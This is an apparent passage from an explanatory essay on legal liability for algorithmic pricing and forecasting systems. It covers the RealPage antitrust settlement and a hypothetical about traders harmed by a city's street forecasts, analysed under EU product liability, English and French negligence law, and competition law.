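The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) alleges that landlords agreed to let RealPage use their confidential data on leases and occupancy, which its software used to recommend rents to their competitors. The landlords also allegedly agreed to use software whose design aligned their prices, and which included rules called "guardrails" that overrode the model in ways that tended to push rents up. The department also accused RealPage of monopolising, or trying to monopolise, the market for such software.

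High rents are not illegal in themselves. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so the government had to prove an agreement. People can agree without meeting. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter asking for restrictions on cheaper cinemas, and each could see that the others had received it. The distributors complied, and the Supreme Court inferred that they had agreed with one another.

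Buying the same software is not enough to make companies liable. In 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had each licensed the same pricing program. The program did not pool the hotels' confidential data.

The government didn't have to prove that landlords wanted to hurt tenants, but what the landlords knew was relevant to whether they had agreed. It alleged that RealPage and the landlords knew the software would align prices and talked about a rising tide lifting all ships. Attempted monopolisation, however, requires a specific intent to gain a monopoly.

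No court decided whether the allegations against RealPage were true. Under the settlement the Justice Department announced on 24 November 2025, the software may not use competitors' confidential data to recommend rents. RealPage may train its models on confidential data only if the data is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from active leases. It may not stop landlords from overriding a recommendation, and any limit on price changes must apply equally to increases and decreases. A monitor will check compliance for three years. The company pays no penalty and admits no wrongdoing, as Real Estate News (2025) reported. The government defended the terms against eight public comments in its *Response of Plaintiff United States to Public Comments* (2026), published in the Federal Register.

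Renters did get money from separate lawsuits. In October 2026, a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The settlements cover anyone who paid rent at a property licensed for the software between October 2018 and November 2025, according to the official settlement website (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*). The defendants who settled deny wrongdoing. The case shows that people can get compensation for a loss spread over a huge number of them if they can sue together and competition law covers the conduct.

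### What the traders on Canal Street could recover

Suppose the city is in the EU and the supplier released its system after the new directive took effect. The software is a product, but under the directive's preamble information is not, and a list of forecasts is information. The boundary isn't always obvious, because the preamble also counts live traffic data in a navigation system as part of the product. If wrong traffic data made the system unsafe and sent a driver into a flooded underpass, the manufacturer could be liable for his injuries.

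Even if a court considered the software instead of the list, the traders would have to show a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, but the street forecasts were accurate. The directive also covers only certain kinds of damage.

| Loss | Compensation under the directive |
|---|---|
| A trader's lost sales | None, because this is pure economic loss |
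| Damage to shelves used only for business | None |
| Any loss suffered by a company | None, because only individuals can claim |
| Medically recognised depression, and earnings lost because of it | Possible, if a defect caused it |

Pure economic loss is financial loss that doesn't result from injury or property damage. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) describes the same limit for AI agents. A company that sells one under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. JPMorgan, for instance, leaves the client to bear its agent's losses.

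The traders could sue the city for negligence under national law. English courts rarely award damages for pure economic loss, though cases like *Spring* are exceptions. French law has no general rule against such damages, but a claimant must still prove fault and that it caused her loss directly enough. If the city took reasonable care, the claim fails in either country.

Causation would be a further obstacle. Civil courts in England would require a probability above 50 percent that the list caused a trader's failure. In the earlier example, the list caused only 15 of the 70 failures, or 21 percent. A typical trader could win only if it had caused more than 35 of the 70.

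A court could instead award every trader on the failed streets 21 percent of her losses. If the losses on each street were similar, the total would match the damage the list did, although many traders would receive money for failures it didn't cause. The House of Lords rejected a comparable approach in *Gregg v Scott* (2005). A doctor's delay had reduced a cancer patient's chance of recovery from 42 to 25 percent, and the patient got nothing, because he would probably not have recovered even without the delay.

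Competition law wouldn't help unless the facts were different. Banks that independently consult a public list haven't agreed on anything. The case would resemble the allegations against RealPage if the banks gave the supplier their confidential lending plans and agreed to follow its forecasts. It would resemble Google Shopping if the supplier dominated the forecasting market, owned buildings on Station Road and favoured them in its list.

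The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 to help claimants prove fault, but withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act was already a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The withdrawn directive would have helped claimants against a city only if the city had been careless, by making its fault easier to prove.

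### Whether strict liability would deter useful systems

Critics of strict liability, which is liability without fault, object that it can stop companies from offering systems that do more good than harm. Suppose a forecasting system is worth €10 million to a city, does €2 million of damage, and earns its supplier €1 million in profit before compensation. If the supplier has to pay for the damage, it loses €1 million and withdraws a system that would have left people €8 million better off.

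The usual reply is that the supplier can raise its price. If it charges €2 million more, the city still has a large net gain, and the people who suffer the damage no longer subsidise everyone else. Strict liability also gives the supplier a reason to prevent harm that a court might never attribute to carelessness. According to the directive's preamble, liability without fault is the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technology fairly, and clearer rules will encourage people to adopt AI. The Commission must report on the directive's costs and benefits by December 2030.

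This reply works less well for street forecasts, because Station Road gains much of what Canal Street loses. Suppose the list costs Canal Street's traders €5 million, brings Station Road's traders €4 million, and saves the rest of the city €2 million by directing repairs better. The city gains €1 million overall, but a supplier that had to pay the full €5 million might withdraw the list. Economists have used this argument to defend the rule that pure economic loss is not compensated. The rule leaves Canal Street's traders without compensation, though the city could tax some of Station Road's gains and use the money to help them move.
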